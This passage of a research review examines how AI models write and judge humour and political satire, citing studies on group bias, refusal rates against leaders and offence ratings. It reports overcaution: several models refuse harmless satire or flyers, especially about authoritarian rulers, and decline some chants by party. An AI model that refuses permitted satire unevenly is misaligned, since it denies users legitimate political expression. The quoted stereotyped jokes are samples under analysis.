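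To find jokes at a group's expense, the researchers searched a collection of 10,000 jokes, mostly from Reddit and the data site Kaggle, and kept 737. They found 119 usable jokes about Black people and 72 about women, but only 21 about men and too few about White or rich people to include any. A model trained on human-written collections like this one learns from far more jokes mocking some groups than others.

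The 737 jokes produced wider gaps, even when neither person in the conversation belonged to the group in the joke. The models inferred malice 73.1% of the time when a White speaker told a Black listener jokes about Chinese people, and 44.3% when the two swapped places. The jokes insult Chinese people equally in both cases. A safety filter that relied on such a model could therefore pass or block the same text depending on a detail about the speaker.

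The researchers had planned to label each joke by the kind of stereotype it used, with four categories: sociability (warm and likeable), morality (honest), ability (intelligent or skilled) and agency (assertive or dominant). They discarded these labels after inspecting them and report no results by category. This is a pity for the study of political humour, because satirists should examine a minister's honesty and competence.

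In a last experiment, each model played the listener and replied to the joke in character. GPT-4o scored how warmly each reply received the joke, from 1 to 5. With detailed character profiles and no stated relationship, Grok's replies scored 2.3 for privileged speakers and 4.4 for marginalised speakers. The 2.1-point gap was the largest of the five models, though this experiment used a faster version of Grok 4 than the one that had refused so evenly. A model's replies can evidently reflect strong assumptions about who may joke with whom even if it rarely refuses. Those assumptions may be accurate, since a poor, blind listener might well dislike a rich stranger's joke, but the experiment had no human listeners to compare with.

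### A comparison from images

Kim and colleagues named a group in every request, which users who want a funny picture or headline usually don't do. In *Humor as a window into generative AI bias*, Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni (2025) studied image requests that named no group. They had ChatGPT revise pictures to make them "funnier" and counted which groups appeared more or less often afterwards. Their preregistered audit covered 600 images from 150 prompts.

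The funnier pictures contained more stereotyped portrayals of old age, high body weight and visual impairment, according to PsyPost's *Scientists just found a novel way to uncover AI biases*. Racial and gender minorities appeared less often. Saumure and colleagues call race and gender "politically sensitive traits", so one possible explanation is that developers worked hardest on the biases most likely to cause a scandal. The audit counted what appeared in the pictures, so it can't establish why.

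Showing fewer minorities in pictures may mean fewer insults, but it also leaves those people out of harmless comedy. Text models often refused to joke about fat people when a request named them, yet ChatGPT added heavier people to pictures when the instruction was only to be funny. The two studies tested different systems, one on text and the other on images. Still, a safeguard that reacts to the name of a group in a request wouldn't stop a stereotype that the model adds by itself, which is how the punchlines in Dogra and colleagues' experiment went wrong.

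### Rival politicians

A counterfactual test of jokes about politicians keeps the request fixed and swaps one party's leader for another's. The earliest attempts used verse. McGee (2023), in *Is Chat Gpt Biased Against Conservatives?*, had ChatGPT write limericks about American politicians and noticed that liberals seemed to get positive ones and conservatives negative ones. He extended the sample to 80 and concluded that, at least in some cases, the model favoured liberals. This is weak evidence because McGee enlarged the sample after seeing the pattern, and any limericks that first suggested it can't also test it independently. A limerick also need not be satire, so the result may reflect ChatGPT's default tone more than its willingness to mock anyone.

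The best-known complaint of that month was about praise. Guynn (2023) reported in *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* that ChatGPT declined to write a poem about Donald Trump's "positive attributes" but wrote one calling Joe Biden "a leader with a heart so true".

Larger studies that did not involve humour point the same way. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) asked 18 models about policy, and they refused to discuss the positive aspects of Trump's policies 21.0% of the time, compared with 15.8% for Biden's. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) found that, across several languages, models attached more positive sentiment to left-leaning politicians and more negative sentiment to far-right ones. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found a negative bias towards right-conservative parties in the Netherlands,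 Norway and Spain. These results suggest that models would joke more harshly about the right than about the left, but that is a guess, because a bias in classifying sentences may not carry over to writing comedy.

Developers now run their own paired tests, and at least one includes humour. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same thing from opposing political perspectives. One of the nine task types is humour, with requests that begin "tell me a funny story". Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses in a pair were equally helpful and thorough.

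| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Later Claude models scored about the same, with 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's *Election safeguards update*.

These scores are weak evidence about satire because Anthropic published no separate result for humour. If the nine task types are equally common, humour accounts for 150 of the 1,350 pairs, and a model could fail all 150 and still score 89%. The test also covers mainly American politics and includes only one reply to each request.

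The grading has a weakness that matters more for jokes than for essays. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 graded some of the same pairs, it sometimes passed a pair in which one reply looked helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. If the user had asked for satire, a story that savages one party could pass as equal to a pleasant story that leaves the other party alone.

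Anthropic also measures how often replies acknowledge the opposing view, for instance with "however" or "although". This is reasonable for an explanation of health policy but suits satire poorly, because a satirical headline that included the views of the minister's supporters would score well but no longer be satire.

A better test would give a model the same request for a satirical headline about leaders of rival parties, after comparable events, and have readers from both parties rate how sharp and how insulting each headline is. Nobody appears to have published such a test for current models.

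### Leaders who can punish their critics

The evidence is better for comparisons between countries, and it includes satire. In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) reported on a study by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The study compared countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with countries that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile, Japan and Taiwan). The headline is slightly inaccurate, because the second group is not all Western and the researchers tested the underlying models rather than the chatbots built on them.

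The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) put seven requests to ten models in March 2026. Two requests were for satirical limericks, one of them depicting or endorsing violence. The others were for a protest flyer, a justification of violence and three yes-or-no opinions. Each request named one of four targets per country, such as the king, a named president or the ruling party, and the researchers repeated each one five times. They wrote in English from an Australian internet address, so none of the restrictive laws applied to them.

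They defined refusal in a way that suits satire. A limerick that praised its target, or that failed to mention a single bad trait or action, counted as a refusal even if it rhymed. Models refused 14% of the flyers and non-violent limericks about permissive countries and 34% of those about restrictive ones. The average hides very different models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
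|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

These figures combine flyers and limericks, and models generally refused flyers more often, perhaps because a flyer can bring people onto the street. For several models, refusals of flyers alone could explain the whole difference. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, would reach 30% by refusing 60% of flyers and no limericks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an exception, because even if it had refused every flyer about the restrictive countries, it would have had to refuse about 18% of the limericks to reach 59%. The study does show that models refused some satire, but the gap for limericks alone is probably smaller than the one in the headlines.

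The models treated individual leaders unevenly when asked to write flyers against them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman or the King of Thailand. One of its refusals, about Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, cited a rule against such material on any political figure "regardless of country". Gemini 3 Pro wrote all five flyers against Erdoğan but refused all five against the King of Cambodia. Its refusals over the Cambodian and Thai monarchs nearly always mentioned laws against insulting royalty. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations don't reliably show why a model refused.

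The study can't separate the effect of national law from other possible causes, because its ten hand-picked countries differ in much besides their laws. Taiwan protects free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive countries. The models may avoid anything that resembles a dispute with China. They may also have been influenced by news coverage that warns of the danger of protest.

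Refusal rates for violent requests, by contrast, were similar for permissive countries (94%) and restrictive ones (92%). Most models generally refused these requests whoever the target was. Grok 4 Fast wrote violent satire most often, complying with 35% of the requests.

### Equal treatment, or more latitude against the powerful?

Comedians distinguish "punching up", or mocking people with more power, from "punching down". Most of the models Kim and colleagues tested roughly followed a rule of punching up when they chose between groups. Many of the models in the Oversight Board's study did the reverse with heads of state, giving more protection to rulers who jail their critics. People may object to one of these patterns but not the other, depending on what they think fairness requires.

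The best argument for equal treatment is that a model is badly placed to judge who has power. It can't verify who is asking or see where the joke will end up. To favour punching up, it needs a ranking of groups, and no ranking holds everywhere. The models in Kim and colleagues' test protected Muslims more than Christians, which makes some sense in the United States but would protect the majority against the minority in a Muslim-majority country. Excusing malice from disadvantaged speakers can also be patronising, because it treats them as harmless. Kim and colleagues conclude that a model should refuse malicious jokes and write benign ones, whether gay people are joking about straight people or the reverse.

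The argument is stronger for parties, because a company whose model serves voters of every party would be taking sides if it decided which parties deserved ridicule. American regulators have a related concern. In *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026), the commentator Clay Calvert notes that the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy against ideologically motivated distortions in answers to factual questions. He considers the commission's premise speculative, and a joke is in any case not an answer to a factual question.

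People who would allow harsher jokes about the powerful reply that the same words affect different targets differently. A joke that bankers are greedy does bankers little harm, while a joke that cleaners are stupid repeats something cleaners may already hear from employers. In politics, ridicule is one of the few checks available to people without power, and a minister can answer it publicly. The Oversight Board points out that international human rights law gives political expression especially strong protection and treats laws that punish criticism of governments as illegitimate. On this view, rulers who imprison satirists have the weakest claim to be protected from a model's jokes.

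A model can also treat countries equally while refusing many requests. GPT-5.2 treated permissive and restrictive countries almost identically, refusing nearly a quarter of requests about each, while Grok 4 Fast refused none. A model that refused every political joke would pass any test that measures only differences. Whatever one thinks about power, a test of fairness has to report how much satire a model writes as well as how evenly it treats different targets.

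Latitude is difficult to apply because parties disagree about who is vulnerable. In Gizmodo's *I Asked AI to Create a Pro-ICE Chant*, a journalist asked chatbots for chants about ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. ChatGPT and Claude declined to write a chant in the agency's favour, though they had written chants against it, and defended those as speech for people at risk of harm. That distinction will seem obvious to someone who worries about deportation, but a supporter of the agency will see a chatbot that campaigns for the other side. Satire on immigration would raise the same problem, even though chants aren't jokes.

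Much of the disagreement goes away if how sharp a joke can be depends on the target's office and what they do with it, not on the groups they belong to. Two transport ministers from rival parties who both flew to rail summits should then get equally sharp jokes, and sharper ones than a passenger on the same flight. This leaves open how to treat jokes about whole groups, where Kim and colleagues' equal standard still conflicts with the case for punching up. It does settle how to joke about a foreign-born minister, who is powerful as a minister and may be vulnerable as an immigrant. A model can joke about his flight to a rail summit but not about his accent. It would get this wrong if it refused the first joke because of the word "immigrant" or wrote the second because of the word "minister".

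## When do readers take offence at a joke about a politician or a tragedy?

A joke that is only about a minister's conduct can still offend people. Suppose a foreign-born transport minister flies to a rail summit, and a week later a train derails, killing three passengers. A user asks a model for jokes about the news, and it writes the four below. Readers would object to each for a different reason.

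> The minister has apologised for the derailment. We expect a translation by Friday.

This joke attacks the minister's identity. It reuses the accent joke for a new story, and it would work just as well if he had handled the accident perfectly.

> On the bright side, three fewer passengers will be claiming for the delay.

The joke alludes to the railway's poor punctuality, but it mocks the people who died. Mocking victims offends even readers who can't stand the minister.

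> The minister cancelled the track inspection to pay for his flight.

If he did not cancel the inspection, the joke makes a false factual claim that readers could believe, and those who do will blame him for three deaths. Satirists exaggerate all the time, but nobody would believe an obvious exaggeration, such as that he had replaced the inspectors with garden gnomes.

> The minister promises that trains will be back to their usual lateness by Monday.

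This joke is about conduct, doesn't target the dead and makes no claim that anyone would take literally, but its timing is bad. Bereaved families would probably find it cruel on the evening of the accident, although it would have been routine a month earlier. In 2014, Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren, who had proposed benign violation theory, and Lawrence Williams tracked how people reacted to jokes about Hurricane Sandy. The jokes became funnier as time passed after the disaster, then less funny once it no longer seemed threatening.

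A model could detect the attack on identity from the text alone. To avoid the other problems, it needs information about who died, whether anyone cancelled an inspection and what day it is. A filter that checks only the text would therefore miss some of the most hurtful jokes, however well it detects insults.

### Twenty raters for every joke

People also disagree about whether a joke is offensive. HaHackathon, a 2021 contest in predicting reactions to humour, measured how much. Its 10,000 texts were 8,000 tweets and 2,000 short jokes from Kaggle (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2021, *SemEval-2021 Task 7*). Half of the Kaggle jokes mocked a group that is a common target of hate speech, and the other half mentioned such a group without mocking it. Twenty Americans aged 18 to 70, five from each of four age bands, judged each text. If they found it funny or offensive, they rated how funny or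 offensive it was from 1 to 5.

The organisers asked raters about two kinds of offence. A text was "generally" offensive if it targeted people simply for belonging to a group or was likely to offend many people. It was "personally" offensive if the raters felt offended themselves or on someone else's behalf. The contest used only the general scores.

To measure agreement, the organisers used Krippendorff's alpha,

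$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement among the raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance would produce. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The raters mostly agreed on whether a text was trying to be funny (0.736) but hardly at all on how funny it was (0.124). Agreement on offence was moderate (0.518).

The offence figure may overstate how much readers agree about jokes. More than 60% of the tweets scored 0.1 or less out of 5 for offence, and raters agree more easily when many of the texts are plainly harmless. Even so, 5,754 of the 10,000 texts scored above zero, so at least one rater found some offence in each of them.

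An average score can hide this kind of split. If all 20 raters give one joke a 1 for offence, and 16 give another joke a 0 while four give it a 5, both jokes average 1.0. A model trained only on averages would not distinguish a joke that everyone finds mildly tasteless from one that a few find deeply hurtful.

These raters also tended to find offensive jokes less funny. The correlation between humour and offence was −0.42 among the Kaggle jokes but close to zero among the tweets. Dogra and colleagues found the opposite with their Reddit-trained scorer, which gave toxic jokes higher humour scores. The most likely explanation is that the audiences differed. People who vote on r/Jokes have chosen to be there, whereas HaHackathon's raters were a paid panel with equal numbers from each age band.

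The organisers removed tweets about American politics and the pandemic from the data because topical jokes are hard to understand once the event has passed. The ratings are therefore informative about attacks on identity but provide little evidence on jokes about politicians or tragedies, and raters had no reason to consider whether a joke was true or came too soon after the event.

### Who takes offence?

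In *Crossing the Line*, Meaney (2020) criticised earlier contests for averaging all raters' scores as if a joke had one correct humour score. She argued that the same text can be funny to one group and offensive to another. She proposed collecting raters' age, gender and education, averaging scores within whichever grouping produced the most agreement, and having systems predict how a particular group would react.

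Meaney tried the idea by asking ten people aged 18 to 25 and ten aged 55 to 70 to act as social media moderators and label 60 texts. One was a joke that rated women's looks using the scoring system of blackjack. Seven older and six younger people found it offensive, but three of those six younger people labelled it "humorous and offensive", which none of the older people did. The groups therefore differed mainly on whether the joke was also funny. One joke and 20 people can't establish a difference between generations. She found no clear differences by gender.

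In a much larger test, *Don't Take it Personally* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) analysed about 120,000 HaHackathon ratings by age and gender. Raters aged 56 to 70 were the most likely to give the maximum score for general offence, while those under 41 gave more low scores. This fits a Dutch study by Giselinde Kuipers, which Meaney had cited, where older people found younger people's humour offensive. Both results contradict the popular idea that young people are more easily offended.

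Women gave higher offence scores than men, but the difference was small. In comparisons of men's and women's average scores, men scored higher on general offence 47% of the time and on personal offence 41% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Knowing a reader's gender would improve a prediction only slightly. The age differences were statistically significant, but with so many ratings even tiny differences would be significant.

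Men and women differed much more on some individual jokes. In one, the speaker claims to "help blind kids" and then explains that "blind" is a verb. Women rated its offensiveness 2.2 on average, and men rated it 0.17. Men were more offended than women by a crude joke set outside a gay bar, with averages of 2.4 and 0.85. Both jokes are among the 40 texts with the widest gaps, and each average comes from only about ten people, so chance probably explains part of the difference.

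Personal offence affected how funny men found a joke, but general offence made almost no difference. Women found jokes less funny with either kind of offence. Meaney and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who were made to feel powerful rated jokes about others as funnier and less offensive. If that result holds more widely, the people who commission and approve jokes may misjudge how the targets will take them.

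The closest evidence on tragedies is an Italian study of pandemic humour, in which women and older people found the jokes less funny and more unpleasant. Nobody collected the raters' party loyalties for HaHackathon's published analyses, although party loyalty would probably affect reactions to a joke about a minister more than age would.

### Damage that nobody complains about

A joke can also damage its target without offending the people who laugh at it. *Softening the Blow or Sharpening the Blade* (Rucker and Jazaieri, 2025) tested whether satire hurts a person's reputation more than direct criticism. In the first study, 1,311 people each watched one of 40 YouTube videos that criticised 20 famous men, either through satire or directly. For example, some people saw a comedy sketch about the American footballer Tom Brady and a scandal over deflated balls, while others saw a critical press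 conference about it.

Viewers found the satirical and direct videos equally critical, but those who saw satire rated the target's reputation lower on a scale from 1 to 7. Young (2025), in *Satire “sharpens the blade” of criticism*, calls the reputations "slightly worse", but neither she nor Kellogg Insight's *Does Satire Soften the Blow of Criticism?* (2025) gives an effect size. A sketch and a press conference also differ in many ways besides satire.

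The experiments with still images are more convincing because less changed between conditions. Nearly 300 people saw a photograph of the football manager José Mourinho, who is known for losing jobs. The photograph appeared alone, with a headline criticising his record, or with a headline making fun of it. His reputation was lowest among people who saw the satirical headline. The pattern was the same for an invented person and a famous woman.

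Rucker and Jazaieri suspected that satire makes its targets seem less human. They asked 185 people whether Mourinho was capable of acting with intention, thinking at a high level and feeling emotions. People who had read the satirical headline gave lower ratings than those who had read the direct criticism, and lower ratings were associated with a worse reputation. This doesn't prove that seeing him as less human damaged his reputation, because the satire might have made people dislike him in general and so lowered both.

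Their other evidence for dehumanisation is weaker. They used software to count words about human qualities in 10,455 public comments under the videos, and found fewer under the satirical ones. In Kellogg Insight's example, a comment comparing Jeff Bezos to Satan had no such words, while one under a directly critical video scored 2.7% despite calling other commenters "idiot trolls". People who comment on comedy may also be joining in with the joke.

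The researchers tested one remedy. After 477 people had watched a satirical or directly critical video about Kevin Burns, a former head of the e-cigarette company Juul, some imagined a pleasant, relaxed conversation with him and the others imagined an outdoor scene. Satire did more damage than direct criticism among those who imagined the scene, but not among those who imagined the conversation. In a repeat of the study with another celebrity, imagining a pleasant experience also made the target of satire seem more human. These findings help to explain the effect, but the remedy is hard to use because few satirists would ask readers to imagine a pleasant conversation with the politician they are mocking.

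It is uncertain how well these results apply to politicians. Kellogg Insight mentions an earlier study in which people who watched political comedy thought better of the US Congress than people who watched ordinary political news. In another, Tina Fey's impression of Sarah Palin, then a candidate for vice-president, lowered approval of Palin. Targets also sometimes deserve a worse reputation. If the minister neglected the railways, a joke that makes voters think less of him has served its purpose, but making him seem unable to think or feel is a different effect. An experiment could compare the joke about his train with the joke about his accent to test whether this second effect depends on what satire mocks.

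The previous section's argument that a minister can answer ridicule publicly also looks a little weaker. Young notes other research in which people viewed satirists more favourably than gossips, and that may make it harder for a target to respond.

### Does it matter that a machine wrote the joke?

Readers might forgive a machine because it feels no contempt, or resent being mocked by something they can't mock back. The closest test of these ideas is *Types of humor that robots can play* (Tay, Low and colleagues, 2016), in which a human actor performed racist and sexist jokes along with jokes that disparaged nobody, and a robot copied his performance. The 58 student participants showed less disgust at the racist and sexist jokes when the robot told them, but found the other jokes funnier from the human.

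This suggests readers may be more lenient with machines, but the evidence is a decade old. The students probably didn't think the robot had written its jokes. People now know that chatbots write their own, and they may hold the developer responsible. The students were also watching a physical robot perform, which could seem comical in itself.

Experiments that change only the label better isolate its effect. Bower and Steyvers (2021), in *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression*, had 83 people rate 60 jokes from Reddit, all written by humans. Each joke was labelled "human" for some people and "AI" for others. The average ratings, 2.83 and 2.77 on a scale from 0 to 5, did not differ significantly.

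Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *A funny companion*, found much the same with 90 Chinese puns. Their 57 participants believed they were messaging either a person or a chatbot, and found the puns about equally funny in both cases. In recordings of the brain's electrical activity, however, puns attributed to a chatbot produced a weaker response to the clash of meanings and a stronger later response, which the researchers link to emotion and evaluation.

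Neither experiment can settle the question of offence. Bower and Steyvers left out jokes that seemed sexist, racist or otherwise offensive, and jokes about particular events such as elections. Rao and colleagues left out aggressive and dark humour. Labelling a harmless joke as machine-written evidently doesn't spoil it, but the label might still change how people react to a cruel joke.

Readers may not be able to tell whether a person or a model wrote an insult unless it is labelled. In *The Roast of GPT4o* (*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor*, CHum 2026), Jens Lemmens and colleagues mixed lines from televised celebrity roasts with roasts written by GPT-4o. People who rated the lines without knowing their source gave the human and machine lines scores that did not differ significantly, and they were poor at guessing which were which. That doesn't show that the lines were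 equally good or equally offensive. Celebrities at a roast have also agreed to be insulted, whereas a minister who is being satirised has not.

Readers may also find it hard to tell machine-written satirical headlines from human ones by quality. USC Today reports that 200 people in an experiment found ChatGPT's headlines as funny as those from *The Onion*, although the students in Horvitz and colleagues' study preferred *The Onion*'s. If readers can't tell the difference, any leniency towards machines will help only when they know a machine wrote the joke.

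In *Humor Style Drives Laughter, Topic Shapes Acceptability*, Velentza and Bosser (2026) had a robot tell 16 students at a French university eight jokes written by GPT-4, four about people in the class and four about French politics. The students did not find the political jokes significantly less funny, but they called them appropriate only 68% of the time, compared with about 81% for all the jokes. However, the classmates had approved the stories that inspired the personal jokes. No human told the same jokes for comparison, so the students might have found political jokes from a lecturer just as improper.

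A language model can avoid some of these problems by joking about itself, though this doesn't help a user who wants satire about a derailment. In *Not Human, Funnier*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a comedy agent that joked about being an AI, and an audience of 32 people found it funnier than an ordinary GPT agent.

Nobody appears to have tested whether readers find a joke about a politician more or less offensive when they are told a machine wrote it. Researchers could easily do so by showing readers the same jokes, telling half the readers that a machine wrote them, and asking how offensive each joke was.

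### Can a model predict offence?

HaHackathon's best system predicted the average offence score with a typical error of 0.41 points on the scale from 0 to 5. Its error was 0.26 for tweets, most of which were harmless, and 0.76 for the Kaggle jokes. Systems did badly on irony. For example, they gave a high offence score to a riddle that asks why black people eat fried chicken and answers, "Because it tastes good." The human raters did not, presumably because the punchline undercuts the stereotype that the question brings to mind.

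Predicting disagreement was even harder. The organisers called a joke controversial if its humour ratings varied more than usual, and asked systems to identify the controversial ones. The top-ranked team was right 49.4% of the time. Calling every joke uncontroversial would have been right about 54.6% of the time, though teams were ranked more on finding controversial jokes than on overall accuracy. Five teams got exactly the scores they would have got by calling every joke controversial. These were small models from 2021, and the task was about funniness, but the results show that a system can predict a joke's average rating fairly well without being able to predict whether the joke will divide people.

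A different problem with newer models is that they resemble one another. Some of the agreement Fettach and colleagues found between models in their card game had little to do with humour. A simple statistical model given only the cards' topics and order, without the sentence to be completed, predicted Grok 4's choice in 36% of rounds. DeepSeek-V3.2 markedly favoured the third card in the list, and Grok 4 the last.

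Only one person chose in each round, so the researchers couldn't measure how often two people would have agreed. A model's low match with one player may partly reflect how much people's tastes differ. The researchers found no sign that the models suited any particular demographic group better, but they had too few players to detect subtle differences.

A related study in the proceedings that Miller and colleagues edited compared jokes from five sizes of the Qwen3 model. An automated judge's ranking of the jokes exactly matched the order of model size, while human raters found no significant difference overall. The order and length of the jokes influenced the judge much more than they influenced people.

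This matters for anyone who asks several models whether a joke is safe to publish. If the errors of $n$ judges all have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, averaging their scores is only as good as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With five models and an assumed correlation of 0.5, that comes to about 1.7. Adding more models could never take it above 2, and wouldn't correct a bias that they all share.

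A model would be more useful if it said who is likely to object to a joke and why. For the joke about trains returning to "their usual lateness", it could warn that three people died that morning and that their families may read the joke. It has much less evidence for answering a user who asks how many days to wait before telling it.

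## How do culture and language change what a joke means?

Many customs vary from place to place, including how long people wait after a disaster before joking about it. Jokes also rely on cultural presuppositions, the things a reader must already know or believe for a joke to work. The railway jokes presuppose that trains run late. British and German readers would know that from experience, but the jokes might puzzle readers in Japan, where trains are famous for being on time.

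Readers miss a joke when they don't know a fact it depends on, but they can also understand it perfectly and feel insulted because they reject a belief behind it.

### One joke in three countries

Suppose an elderly president who gives government jobs to his relatives has not appeared in public for a week, and his office denies that he has died. A user asks a model for a joke about it, and the model writes this one.

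> The president's office insists that he is not dead. He will rise on the third day and appoint two more cousins.

Readers in a mostly secular country with a Christian past would probably take the joke as intended. They would recognise the resurrection of Jesus and see that the joke is about an office that hides the truth and a president who favours his family. To do this, they have to work out what the words refer to, then who the target is, then whether the breach is harmless. In each of three other invented countries, a different step goes wrong.

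The first country has had a civil war between ethnic groups, and jokes about ethnicity are taboo. People there call anyone from their own ethnic group "cousin", so they misread the joke about nepotism as a warning that the president's ethnic group is taking over the state.

Most people in the second country are devout Christians. They understand every word, and many of them want the president gone. But the reference to the resurrection makes them think the joke mocks Christ, so they misidentify its target. If few people there knew the Easter story, the joke would fall flat, because "the third day" would sound like an ordinary appointment.

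People in the third country believe that talking about someone's death can bring it about. They understand the references and identify the target correctly, and may even agree about the cousins, but they don't find the joke harmless. According to benign violation theory, people have to find a joke harmless to find it funny. In countries with laws against insulting the head of state, the joke could also be dangerous to share.

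Tests that ask models to explain jokes, such as the one by Loakman and colleagues, mainly cover the first two steps. They don't measure whether a model can predict that readers will find a joke harmless. A model asked for "a joke about the president" also has to guess where the readers live, because a request in English could come from almost anywhere.

### The Ethiopian police stations

*HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) includes a real joke that depends on an insulting belief. Ajayi and Mitra, who work at Carnegie Mellon University Africa, trained a small, 7-billion-parameter model, also called HumorGen, to write jokes. First, two larger models wrote 24 jokes for each of 1,200 headlines and word pairs from MWAHAHA, four in the voice of each of six comic characters, including a cynic and an anxious overthinker. Llama 3.3 70B then compared the jokes in pairs and chose the funnier one. The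 ten best-ranked jokes for each prompt, 12,000 in all, became the training data.

On a new set of 400 prompts, again judged by Llama, HumorGen ranked third of 15 models, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. This rank may be too high, because HumorGen had been trained on jokes that Llama favoured. A second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, produced a similar ranking, but HumorGen was built from a Qwen model and trained partly on jokes written by another Qwen model.

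Ajayi and Mitra also tried HumorGen on African headlines, using an ordinary request with no comic character. One headline reported that Ethiopia was experimenting with "smart" police stations that have no officers. HumorGen wrote a joke in which the robots ask only whether you have washed your hands, and even artificial intelligence can't handle "the truth of Ethiopian public hygiene". Ajayi and Mitra label the joke offensive and present it as a limitation of machine-written humour, but don't analyse it.

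A satirist could find plenty to mock in the headline, such as a government that expects victims of crime to report it to a machine. The joke mocks ordinary Ethiopians instead. The punchline is about hygiene, which the headline doesn't mention, so it works only for readers who already believe that Ethiopians are dirty, and Ethiopians are the least likely to believe this. Like the accent joke, it could be made about almost any news involving the people it targets.

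A second version of HumorGen, with extra training on pairs of better and worse jokes, joked about the policy by calling the same stations "vending machines for justice". It then compared them to the DMV, the American office that issues driving licences and is notorious for its queues. An Ethiopian reader might not know what the DMV is, but would have no reason to feel insulted. The reference fits a pattern that Magdy, Kwon and colleagues note in *JAWAHER*, where they write that many models lean towards Western and especially English-speaking cultures.

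The stereotype in the hygiene joke could have come from HumorGen's training jokes or from the Qwen model's earlier training. The instructions for all six comic characters banned racism, sexism, slurs and "punching down at vulnerable groups", but only the larger models that wrote the training jokes received them. HumorGen was trained on the finished jokes without those instructions. A single example isn't enough to tell where the stereotype came from or how often HumorGen writes such jokes.

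The Llama judge, meanwhile, was picking the funnier joke. In the 400-prompt test, it also listed what was wrong with each losing joke. It chose "weak punchline" in 69% of 41,976 comparisons and "offensive" in only 0.5%, or about 210, but this count leaves out any offensive jokes that won. Only 50 of the prompts were news headlines, and the others included harmless lines such as "Bananas are technically berries." The African headlines were not part of this test, so the figure doesn't show how the judge would have treated the hygiene joke.

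Human raters were unlikely to catch the problem either. Three native English speakers, all master's students in computer science or artificial intelligence, chose the funnier joke in 60 pairs, and nobody asked them about offence. Ajayi and Mitra had selected these raters from 12 candidates partly for how well they agreed with one another, which tends to exclude people with unusual reactions. Even so, all three agreed on only 19 pairs, compared with about 15 expected from random choices. The Llama judge matched the majority on 35 pairs. Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in eight, though Ajayi and Mitra consider the result well above chance.

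The paper also contains political jokes that fail in ways it doesn't discuss. A version of HumorGen trained on one comedian's material wrote a joke about lawmakers from Panama angering China by visiting Taiwan, and the joke relied on chopsticks and a "kung-fu chop". Ajayi and Mitra use it as an example of a stale riddle format and don't mention the stereotype.

In a joke about the COP30 climate summit, HumorGen wrote that Brazil was letting "the guy who burned every Amazon tree" host the meeting. If that means the president, it isn't clear which one. Deforestation rose under Jair Bolsonaro, but it had fallen under Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was in office when Brazil hosted the summit. A foreign reader who vaguely remembers the forest burning might laugh, but a Brazilian would notice that the joke blames the wrong man.

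### When the way of speaking is the joke

HumorGen wrote about Africa in English. Writing in the readers' own language brings a further difficulty when that language has several varieties, as Arabic does. Arabic speakers use a formal variety, Modern Standard Arabic, for news and speeches, and a local dialect for everyday talk. The dialects differ greatly. *AL-QASIDA* (2024), a study of how well models handle them, cites an estimate that Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic are about as mutually intelligible as Spanish and Romanian.

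Switching between formal and everyday speech can be funny without any other punchline. *The humorous standard*, a study of Tunisia, describes how a speaker who switches to formal Arabic may amuse listeners and feel embarrassed. A rough English equivalent would be a transport minister announcing, "Verily, the 8.15 hath been delayed." Satirists use the contrast deliberately. In *Colloquial Arabic as a decolonial language*, Barahmeh, Medfouni and Fras (2026) examine how Jordanian satirical writing mixes formal and colloquial Arabic.

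A study in the proceedings that Miller and colleagues edited looks at whether models notice such things. It sorts the mechanisms of Arabic humour into three layers:

- Pragmatic mechanisms depend on what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as in sarcasm.
- Semantic mechanisms depend on the meanings of words, as in a pun.
- Sociolinguistic mechanisms depend on who speaks in which way, as in a sudden change from dialect to formal Arabic.

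The researchers illustrate the layers with 13 jokes in Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf, Tunisian and Iraqi Arabic. They propose testing models with minimal pairs, two texts that differ in one feature. In the English example, replacing "Verily, the 8.15 hath been delayed" with "Sorry, the 8.15's late" keeps the information but removes the joke. A model that explains both sentences the same way has missed the register, or level of formality. The framework also includes a scoring guide and a structured list of the kinds of cultural knowledge that jokes rely on.

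In a small trial of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the recurring failures were in interpreting sarcasm, reasoning about contrasts in register, knowing dialect words and supplying cultural background. A model that misses sarcasm can mistake a joke mocking a ruler for praise.

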